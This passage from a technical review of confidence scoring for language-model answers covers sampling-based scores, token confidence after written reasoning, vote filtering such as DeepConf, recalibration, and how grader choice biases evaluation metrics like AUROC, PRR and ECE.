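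This method requires M extra answers for every question and M comparisons by a similarity model, which can make a system several times slower. Beam search adds almost no computation if the system already uses it to write its answers, but it adds most of that extra computation if the system would otherwise decode greedily.

CoCoA Light avoids sampling when the system is in use. Beforehand, developers sample answers to a set of ungraded prompts, measure how much they differ from the greedy answer, and train a small neural network to predict that difference from the language model's internal activations. For a new question, the system generates one greedy answer and multiplies that answer's uncertainty score by the network's prediction. CoCoA Light performed nearly as well as the full method in the tests, but it requires access to activations and a separate network for each model.

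The choice of similarity model also affects the result. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a general-purpose one can miss small but decisive errors in precise reasoning, such as a changed digit. In creative writing, samples should differ, so low similarity doesn't indicate a mistake.

Neither grouping nor CoCoA can catch an error that the model makes every time. In an illustration by Fadeeva and colleagues, a model names Canberra as the capital of the Australian state of Victoria in all five samples, although the answer is Melbourne. Semantic entropy is zero and agreement is 1. CoCoA is also zero, however improbable the answer's wording, because one of its factors, the dissimilarity between the answers, is zero. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes comparing the answers of several models of similar size, since a different model may not repeat the mistake. This could catch errors that only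 one model makes, but not a misconception that all of them learned from similar training data.

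## Answers given after written reasoning

Many current models write a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, before a final answer of only a few tokens. A confidence score can use the tokens of the final answer, the tokens of the whole trace, or a comparison of several traces. The probability of the final answer often predicts errors well when a model answers directly, but after a trace it is usually close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

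### Why the answer becomes certain

Suppose a model attempts the same word problem many times and concludes that the answer is 12 in 60% of its traces and 15 in the other 40%. In either case, it then copies its conclusion into the final answer with a probability of 0.99. The answer token's probability doesn't reflect the 60/40 split, because the uncertainty is about which trace the model will write, and the trace is already written when the model gives its answer.

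The overall probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all possible traces r, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r).

In the example, this sum is about 0.6 for the answer 12. The log records only the last factor, P(a | x, r), for the single trace the model wrote. The fraction of several sampled traces that reach the same answer estimates the whole sum. Measuring agreement can therefore reveal uncertainty that the probabilities of the answer tokens no longer show.

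Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, a model gives a length as 3 inches when the correct answer is 2. The probability it assigns to the wrong answer rises sharply as the reasoning trace approaches that answer, and ends higher than when the model answers without reasoning.

### Sequence probability and agreement after reasoning

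Welch and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images. Their main results are for Qwen3-VL 8B, which they ran both with direct answers and with a prompt to reason first. They also ran a version that its developers had trained to reason. They computed all token scores from the final answer alone, which averaged one to four tokens. They also measured agreement with the most common of ten sampled answers, and used a yes-or-no question to measure P(True). The table gives PRR, where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random.

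| Benchmark | Score | Direct answers | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| | P(True) | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Sequence probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| | P(True) | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
| | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
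| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert multiple choice) | Sequence probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| | P(True) | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming breeds) | Sequence probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| | P(True) | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Sequence probability was better than agreement at detecting errors on all four benchmarks when the model answered directly, but worse on all four when it reasoned first. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 63.6% for direct answers, but its sequence probability was almost useless for finding its errors.

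Prompted reasoning had a similar effect on three other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It lowered the PRR of sequence probability for all four models on all four benchmarks. It raised the PRR of agreement for all four models on three benchmarks, but lowered it on the pet benchmark, which Welch and colleagues had included as a control because naming a breed takes little reasoning. Agreement is therefore a better choice than sequence probability for answers given after reasoning.

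P(True) gave mixed results. When the model reasoned before answering, Welch and colleagues also prompted it to reason before judging its answer. This second round of reasoning may have inflated the probability of the final "yes" in the same way.

Reasoning can still reduce the number of errors users see, because the model makes fewer mistakes. Welch and colleagues measured the chance that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds. On MathVista, this chance fell from 0.143 with direct answers to 0.104 with the reasoning-trained model when sequence probability was the score, and from 0.148 to 0.038 when agreement was the score.

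Calibration error alone would not have shown the loss of ranking. On MathVista, the ECE of sequence probability was 0.214 for direct answers, 0.224 with prompted reasoning and 0.189 for the reasoning-trained model. The slightly lower last figure is about what we would expect from a score that hardly varies. The reasoning-trained model was wrong 19.7% of the time, so a score of exactly 1 for every answer would have had an ECE of 0.197. Across the same three settings, the ECE of agreement fell from 0.242 to 0.135 and then to 0.082.

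Measuring agreement between samples takes many more tokens when each sample includes a trace. The reasoning-trained model's traces on MathVista averaged 1,373 tokens, so ten of them take nearly 14,000. In a test on that benchmark, agreement ranked answers better when more samples were drawn, so a developer can choose how many tokens to use for a better ranking.

### Evidence for the cause

Welch and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence on every score, even after they accounted for whether the answer was right. This is the opposite of what we would expect if length alone inflated confidence.

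Answers that the reasoning trace mentioned more often had higher sequence probabilities, even among wrong answers alone. Agreement and P(True) hardly varied with the number of mentions.

To test whether the mentions caused the rise, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the answer in a finished trace, then recomputed the probability of the same final answer. Accuracy couldn't change, because the answer stayed the same. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the PRR of sequence probability for Qwen3-VL 8B on questions where the trace contained the answer. OK-VQA had 3,900 such questions.

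| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Trace intact | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked in the trace | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Masking mentions of the answer in the reasoning restored nearly all of the lost ranking performance on OK-VQA, which is strong evidence that these mentions cause much of the loss there. Masking restored much less on MathVista. A mathematical derivation can determine the answer without stating it, and the poor result for random masking suggests that masking also removes steps the model needs.

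Welch and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer as the reasoning trace progressed. On MathVista, it rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. As these probabilities approach 1, they become so close together that small differences unrelated to correctness can determine how the answers rank.

The effect was most extreme when the model answered the same question repeatedly. On 200 MathVista problems, Welch and colleagues asked the model to reason and answer again with its earlier attempts still in its context. From the second answer onwards, the probability of the model's answer was close to 1. A system that asks a model to double-check its work in the same conversation shouldn't treat the probability of the repeated answer as new evidence.

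### Averaging over the whole trace

The model is usually less certain of the tokens in the trace than of those in the answer, so a confidence score can use the trace tokens instead. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma and colleagues averaged token probabilities over either the whole response, including the trace, or the final answer alone. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Averaging over the whole response gave the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and problem set with the arithmetic mean, and in all but two with the geometric mean. Both exceptions were small and occurred on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems.

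The table gives accuracy and ECE for two of the models. It also includes P(True) and a score based on dropout.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Whole response | Answer tokens | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
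| Qwen3 8B Thinking | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

Qwen3's answer-token score is as saturated as it was in Welch and colleagues' experiments. The score is almost always 1, so its ECE equals the model's error rate on all three sets.

The whole-response score was well calibrated on GSM8K mainly because Llama's typical token probability happened to be close to its accuracy on those problems, so the low ECE there doesn't show that the score tracks accuracy. On the harder GSMHard set, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.350, and the score's ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.457. An ECE of 0.053 puts the score's average on GSM8K between 0.77 and 0.88. If the score was too high throughout on GSMHard, as so large an ECE suggests, its average there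 was about 0.81. The score therefore fell by at most 0.07 while accuracy fell by 0.47.

The average also depends on decoding settings. A lower temperature makes improbable tokens rarer in the trace, which raises the average even though the model is unchanged. Ma and colleagues sampled from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0 and from the other models at 0.6 or 0.7.

Ma and colleagues found that the geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean on GSMHard for every model. They suggest that occasional improbable steps are evidence of a wrong answer. But the geometric mean of a set of probabilities is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so when both scores are far too high, the geometric mean will have the lower ECE even if improbable steps carry no information about errors.

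Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of Llama's token probabilities on GSM8K but didn't report AUROC or PRR. The curves for right and wrong answers overlapped at first, because many responses open with similar phrases, then separated, with the curve for right answers higher. The whole-response score must therefore contain some information about errors.

Brier scores allow a rough comparison of the whole-response and answer-token averages. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Giving every GSM8K answer a confidence of 0.824 would produce a Brier score of 0.145. The whole-response average scored 0.131, only slightly better. The answer-token average scored 0.167, but improved to 0.134 after recalibration. On these problems, then, the main fault of the answer-token probabilities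 was that they were too high, and they may have held nearly as much information about errors as the whole trace.

### Asking the model, and dropout

P(True) usually requires the model to process the question and the whole trace again in a new prompt. Ma and colleagues also tested a version that adds the query to the end of the original response, so the model can reuse its earlier computation. This cut the tokens to process by an average of 88%, and ECE matched or improved on that of ordinary P(True) in 10 of 15 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered ECE from 0.097 to 0.030 on GSM8K but raised it from 0.333 to 0.465 on GSMHard. Keeping the answer in the model's own turn may have made the model too likely to judge it correct, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions.

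Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use it only in training, but leaving it on afterwards shows how much a prediction depends on any particular part. Ma and colleagues kept the trace and answer fixed, ran the model several times with dropout, and compared the probability distributions at each answer token. If H is entropy, p_t is the distribution from run t and p̄ is the average of all the runs, their measure of disagreement is

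D = H(p̄) − average of H(p_t).

The confidence at each token is 1 − D, with a minimum of 0, and the score is the average over the answer tokens. Suppose one run gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another run reverses them. Averaging the runs gives each candidate a probability of 0.5. The entropy of this average distribution is 0.69, while each run has an entropy of 0.33. D is the difference, 0.37 before rounding the entropies, so the confidence is 0.63. If every run gave the two candidates 0.5 each, D would be 0 and the confidence would be 1, because D measures only disagreement between runs.

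The dropout score had the lowest ECE of all the methods on GSMHard for every model, but Ma and colleagues had chosen the dropout rate for each model and problem set using 100 graded examples. In that sample, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 increased Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on GSM8K from 0.159 to 0.576 but reduced it on GSMHard from 0.308 to 0.141. More dropout makes the runs disagree more and so lowers confidence, which helps when the model is often wrong. Part of the dropout score's advantage therefore comes from using graded answers to set its general level, an adjustment the untuned scores didn't have. The dropout score also takes about five extra runs.

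Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used a related method that makes small random changes to the model's attention weights, calculates the same kind of disagreement at every token, and averages it over the response. They report that, on three sets of mathematics problems, this method identified wrong solutions better than the other scores they tested.

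### Recalibration and its limits

Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of using graded examples to correct the level of a score. The first was temperature scaling for the answer tokens and Platt scaling, a similar correction with two parameters, for P(True). The second was isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an estimate of how often answers with similar scores are right. It can give neighbouring scores the same estimate, but it never gives a higher score a lower estimate.

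Both methods reduced ECE in most cases when the examples came from the same model and problem set. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of the answer-token average from 0.622 to 0.064. Fifty examples often gave most of the improvement, and fewer sufficed on difficult problems. Estimating the model's overconfidence requires wrong answers, and at Llama's accuracy a random sample of 50 contains about 32 of them on GSMHard but only 9 on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues suggest oversampling wrong answers when graded examples are scarce.

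A correction fitted on one model or problem set could worsen calibration on another. The table gives the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer-token average before and after applying corrections fitted on a different model or problem set. The Qwen model is Qwen3 4B Instruct.

| Correction fitted on | Applied to | Before | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
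| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |

In the first two rows, nearly all the scores are close to 1, so the correction mostly learns how often the model is right at such scores. That is about 82% of the time on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard, so a correction fitted to GSM8K leaves the scores far too high for GSMHard, and one fitted to GSMHard makes them far too low for GSM8K. In the Qwen rows, the scores are even more concentrated near 1 than Llama's, so a correction fitted to them can map Llama's slightly lower scores to a probability near zero. A deployed system that receives both easy and difficult questions may therefore need to check its calibration on each kind separately.

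### Choosing among traces for one question

Many systems sample several reasoning traces for each question and return the most common answer. Weighting each trace's vote by a confidence score could improve the result, but the score must be able to rank traces for the same question, which is a different task from ranking answers to different questions.

Suppose a model writes ten reasoning traces for an easy question, and nine reach the right answer. It writes ten more for a hard question, and two reach the right answer. A score of 0.9 for every easy trace and 0.2 for every hard one is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all twenty traces is 0.85. Within either question, all the scores are equal, so AUROC is 0.5. Such a score would help in deciding which question to send to a person, but not in weighting votes among answers to the same question.

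DeepConf is the best-known method for weighting votes by token confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define token confidence at position i from the k most probable tokens, whose probabilities are p₁ to p_k:

Cᵢ = −(log p₁ + … + log p_k) / k.

A higher Cᵢ means more certainty, although the minus sign makes it look like an uncertainty score. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very low probabilities with large negative logarithms, so Cᵢ is high. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. Like token entropy, Cᵢ doesn't depend on which token the model writes. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability.

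Averaging Cᵢ over a whole trace can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore average it over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, which moves along the trace one token at a time. They score a trace in several ways:

- the lowest window average
- the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages
- tail confidence, the average over the last 2,048 tokens

They then keep the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of the traces for a question, add up the scores of the traces that reach each answer, and choose the answer with the largest total. The table compares a simple majority vote over 512 traces with a vote among the top 10% by tail confidence. It shows the percentage of problems solved on two 30-problem mathematics contests.

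| Model | Contest | Majority vote | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

DeepSeek's gain on HMMT amounts to about four problems. The rise from 97.0% to 99.9% and GPT-OSS's loss on HMMT each amount to about one. Fu and colleagues averaged each figure over 64 random draws of traces, which removes most of the chance variation from sampling traces but not from the selection of the contest's 30 problems. They attribute the losses to confident traces that reach wrong answers, and suggest keeping 90% of the traces as a safer option. Weighting traces by average confidence without discarding any changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points,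 so any large gains come from the filtering.

A second version of DeepConf saves computation by stopping low-confidence traces early. For each question, it generates 16 complete traces and uses their lowest window averages to set a threshold. It then stops any new trace whose window average falls below that threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With GPT-OSS 120B on AIME 2025, the stricter setting used 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting over 512 full traces, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Some of the saving comes from generating fewer traces, since the majority-vote baseline always generated all 512.

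### Token confidence or trace length?

In an October 2026 audit, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa found that DeepConf's score may mostly measure the length of the reasoning trace. Mallappa sampled 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and excluded traces that reached the length limit before answering. To remove the effect of problem difficulty, Mallappa computed AUROC within each problem that had both right and wrong answers, then averaged over problems.

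| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter trace ranks higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window average, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking traces from shortest to longest worked better than the window score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line within each problem to predict the window score from the logarithm of the trace's length, then ranked traces by the difference between their actual and predicted scores. This ranking was indistinguishable from guessing on both sets.

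Part of the dependence on length comes from taking a minimum over windows, which tends to fall as a trace gets longer. Token confidence drifts slowly over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and averaging over a long window doesn't remove this drift, so extra windows can still lower the minimum. If token confidences varied independently, averaging 2,048 of them would make their variation about 45 times smaller, and extra windows would hardly matter.

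Mallappa confirmed the effect of length within single traces, where the problem and outcome stay the same. As the scored part of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window average fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidences, which removes the drift but keeps the values, the lowest average fell by 0.15. In random sequences with the same pattern of slow and fast variation as the real traces, it fell by 1.10. Drift alone can therefore produce a fall at least as large as the real one. The minimum matters less on GSM8K, where 75% of the completed traces were shorter than one window and so were scored by their average confidence, which also fell with length.

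Removing the effect of length could also remove some information about errors. A model that is uncertain about a step may go back over it, which both lowers its token confidence and lengthens the trace. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens, and that wrong traces contain more of these words per thousand tokens. Even so, length is the more practical measure, because it requires only a token count, while the window score requires the 20 highest token probabilities at every position and ranks traces no better.

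The scores also did not reliably improve the vote. On MATH500, the full vote of 16 was right 92.0% of the time, and no filter did better. On GSM8K, accuracy with filtering ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full vote, and no score improved accuracy consistently. Stopping traces early was no better than sampling fewer of them. With half the full compute on MATH500, sampling fewer traces was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule. On GSM8K, the accuracies of all the confidence-based rules and of sampling fewer traces were within 0.6 points of each other.

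Only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers, so the study could have missed small effects. Mallappa also notes that the results may not hold for the larger models and harder problems where Fu and colleagues found gains.

Other work supports using length as a signal. Hassid and colleagues, cited by Mallappa, found that the shorter traces for a question are more often right. Devic and colleagues, cited by Welch and colleagues, proposed using trace length as an uncertainty score for reasoning models. Length could be useful across questions because harder questions take longer to solve, and within a question because reasoning that goes wrong takes longer to finish. A length threshold would probably need adjusting for each model, since the reasoning-trained model in Welch and colleagues' tests wrote about eight times as many tokens on MathVista as the prompted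 one.

### Learned scores and parts of a trace

A learned score can use the whole sequence of token confidences, so no one has to decide in advance which part matters. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on graded traces to predict whether a trace's answer is right. Its input is the last 2,048 token confidences of the trace, computed as in DeepConf, without the question or the text. The traces came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mallappa audited.

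NeuralConf separated correct traces from incorrect ones better than tail confidence did on mathematics and science questions, but weighting votes by it raised accuracy only slightly. With 128 traces per question, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each test set had 300 questions, so the gains were about two questions on GSM8K and MMLU and less than one on MATH.

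Liu and colleagues computed AUROC over traces from all the test questions, so a score can get a high AUROC by separating hard questions from easy ones. That doesn't help voting, which has to choose among traces for the same question. They also didn't compare NeuralConf with trace length. Traces shorter than 2,048 tokens leave part of the network's input empty, so it may have learned to use length.

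Short windows near the end of a reasoning trace generally distinguished right from wrong answers better than earlier ones, and the last part of a trace did better than an equally long first part. The last 2,048 tokens usually include much of the model's working as well as its answer, and they may show whether it was still checking and revising its conclusions. This result therefore need not conflict with the finding that the answer's own tokens are uninformative after reasoning.

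By contrast, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, found the most useful signal at the start of a response. They had GPT-4o mini argue for or against the quality of student essays, and a second model graded the arguments. In most of their comparisons, the spread of the log-probabilities of the first three tokens predicted the grade best. The correlations were weak, from 0.09 to 0.39, even though the paper reports only the best of many candidate scores for each comparison. The grades measure how well a model argued, not whether it reached a right answer, so these results don't contradict those for mathematics.

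### Where the studies disagree

Welch and colleagues warn against using token probabilities after reasoning, while Ma and colleagues recommend them as a strong default. They differ mostly because they scored different tokens and measured different things. Both found that answer-token probabilities are overconfident after written reasoning. Ma and colleagues recommend the whole-response average because of its calibration, but Welch and colleagues didn't test such a score. Neither study shows how well that average compares with agreement for ranking answers to different questions.

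Ma and colleagues' average is also compatible with Mallappa's results. A trace's average confidence can be higher on easy questions, which helps to find errors across a dataset, but it can still add no information beyond the trace's length when all the traces answer the same question. Zenn and Geiping found a similar difference for sequence probability.

The studies conflict over whether filtering traces by token confidence improves a vote. Fu and colleagues often found large gains from keeping the top 10% by tail confidence, but the same filter lowered accuracy in all three of Liu and colleagues' tests, including a fall from 81.7% to 74.7% on MMLU. Liu and colleagues suggest that the number of traces explains the difference, since keeping 10% of 512 traces leaves 51 votes and keeping 10% of 128 leaves only 13. The models and problems also differed, and a weaker model may produce more traces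 that are confident but wrong. Fu and colleagues' main comparisons don't include filtering by trace length. They stored 4,096 complete traces for every problem, so filtering those traces by length would show whether confidence adds anything beyond length for large models on difficult problems.

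## Measuring whether a score catches errors

AUROC, PRR and ECE all depend on knowing which answers were right. For a classifier, software compares the predicted label with a known one. Generated text needs a grader because a right answer can be worded differently from the reference answer. For example, "Mary Shelley" and "The novel Frankenstein was written by Mary Shelley" are both right answers to the same question. Graders make mistakes, and some make one confidence score look better than another.

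### How graders work

Word-overlap graders count the words an answer shares with the reference. The most common, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall divides the length of that series by the length of the reference, precision divides it by the length of the answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Mary Shelley", the full sentence above has a recall of 1, a precision of 2/8 and an F1 of 0.40. The wrong answer "Percy Shelley" has an F1 of 0.50, so any F1 threshold that accepts the right answer also accepts the wrong one.

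Embedding graders, such as BERTScore, use a neural network to turn both texts into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Model graders use another model to judge the text. AlignScore is a small model trained to judge whether one text is consistent with another. Other model graders are large language models prompted to give a judgment.

Computing AUROC requires labeling each answer right or wrong, so if a grader gives a continuous score, a threshold is needed to convert it into a label. Published tests of confidence scores have used ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

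### When the grader and the score share a bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of grader matters. They had four models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answer questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA in one sentence each. They tested eight scoring methods, including sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy, semantic entropy and probes trained on graded answers. They compared seven graders:

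- three based on word overlap: ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 and the metric that comes with SQuAD
- two based on embeddings: BERTScore and SentenceBERT
- two models: AlignScore and a prompted Qwen2.5 72B

The ranking of the scoring methods changed with the grader. Santilli and colleagues included answer length as a baseline. It did about as well as the other methods under the overlap and embedding graders, but came last under the model graders.

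To find out which graders to trust, they had four people judge each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5 7B. The two model graders agreed best with these human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Most of the other graders agreed poorly with the labels, and their best thresholds varied between datasets. ROUGE-L F1 favoured short answers, while AlignScore hardly depended on length. The annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so their labels can't be used to find mistakes in the references.

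Santilli and colleagues also proved that grader errors have two different effects, depending on whether they are related to the confidence score. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, b the share graded wrong that really are wrong, and A the true AUROC. Take one answer graded right and one graded wrong, and suppose the grader's errors are unrelated to the score:

- With probability ab, both grades are correct, and the score puts the pair in the right order with probability A.
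- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both grades are incorrect, and the score agrees with them with probability 1 − A.
- Otherwise, the two answers are both right or both wrong, so their order is a coin toss.

Adding up these cases and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. The errors move both values closer to 0.5, the chance level, but the better score still has the higher AUROC as long as a + b is greater than 1. A small test set adds random variation.

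The formula fails if the grader's errors are related to the score. A grader that wrongly rejects the answers in which a score has little confidence makes that score look better than it is. The size of the distortion differs from score to score, so the order can change. In this constructed example, the grader wrongly rejects one long answer:

| Answer | Words | Truth | Grade | Sequence probability | Agreement |
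|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Right | Right | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | Right | Right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 15 | Right | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 6 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 12 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Agreement has an AUROC of 0.89 when measured against the truth and 0.75 against the grades, while sequence probability has 0.56 and 0.88. Testing more answers wouldn't correct this reversed ranking, because the grader would still reject long answers and sequence probability would still be low for them. Subtracting the effect of length from the score, as UNCERTAINTY-LINE does, would stop length from affecting both the score and the grades.

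### Model graders and their faults

Santilli and colleagues recommend model graders because they make fewer errors and are less affected by answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reached the same conclusion using GPT-4o mini as the grader. For Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, switching the grader from ROUGE to GPT-4o mini lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.58 and semantic entropy's from 0.84 to 0.73, which reversed their ranking. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, perplexity's AUROC barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70.

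In the same study, three people labeled 200 of Mistral's answers. Agreement with their labels was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for ROUGE. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on ordinary answers.

Length still helped detect errors with the model grader. Ranking Mistral's answers by length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.69 over three datasets, compared with 0.64 for perplexity and 0.73 for semantic entropy. This differs from Santilli and colleagues' result, perhaps because they asked for a single sentence, which limits how much length can vary. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted refusals as wrong, and a refusal may be longer than a short factual answer, so a strong result for length doesn't prove that the grader is biased.

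Model graders can share other biases with a confidence score. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and helps compute the score, its mistakes may affect both. They suggest that writing style could have a similar effect when models state their confidence in words. Model graders may also still be somewhat biased by length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model judge's errors correlated weakly (0.17) with the length of the text it judged, though it was detecting errors, not grading answers against a reference.

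A model grader also costs more to run, and its verdicts can depend on the prompt. Santilli and colleagues advise checking it against human labels before using it on a new task. The check should compare the grader's accuracy on short and long answers, since high overall accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one group.

### Which measure answers which question

AUROC and PRR both measure how well a score ranks answers, which matters when someone wants to review the least reliable answers first. PRR can also use continuous grades, so it suits translations and summaries, whose quality varies by degree. AUROC would need a cut-off between good and bad translations, and moving that cut-off could change the result.

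ECE is the relevant measure when someone will read the scores as probabilities, for example to apply Chow's rule with a known penalty for errors. It can't replace a measure of ranking, because even a score that hardly varies can have a low ECE.

None of these measures shows how many errors users will see, because that also depends on how often the model is wrong. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve does. This is the formal name for the chance that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds, which Welch and colleagues measured on MathVista. For a model with error rate e, it works out as

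area = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC).

The five answers used to illustrate ranking and calibration had an error rate of 0.4 and an AUROC of 5/6, which gives an area of 0.12. A perfect ranking would give 0.08 and a random one 0.20. Either better ranking or fewer errors can reduce the area.

A score that ranks answers at random has an area of e/2, which helps explain why the area for sequence probability on MathVista fell from 0.143 for direct answers to 0.104 for the reasoning-trained model. Random ranking would have given 0.182 and 0.099, so the improvement came entirely from the second model's higher accuracy. A developer choosing between two complete systems should still prefer the one with the smaller area, but a researcher comparing confidence scores needs AUROC or PRR.

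### False alarms

A detector's usefulness also depends on the error rate. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would give these results:

| Answers that are wrong | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are correct | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
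| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% | 12.9% |

The detector has the same AUROC in every row. At an error rate of 40%, five out of six flagged answers are wrong. At 5%, more than two out of three flags are false alarms. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers will therefore make flags look far more reliable than they are for an accurate model.

A detector with many false alarms can still save work. If 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer can find 40 errors by reading the 135 flagged answers, but would have to read about 800 randomly chosen answers to find as many.

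### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Most papers test a few scores under their own conditions, so their results are hard to compare. LM-Polygraph is an open-source toolkit that computes many scores in a uniform way. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare more than 25 scores on question answering, translation and summarization. The outputs came from two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The table gives PRR by output length, with AlignScore as the grader. The score in the last column is the average similarity between sampled answers, as estimated by a natural language inference model.

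| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability | Semantic entropy | Similarity of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
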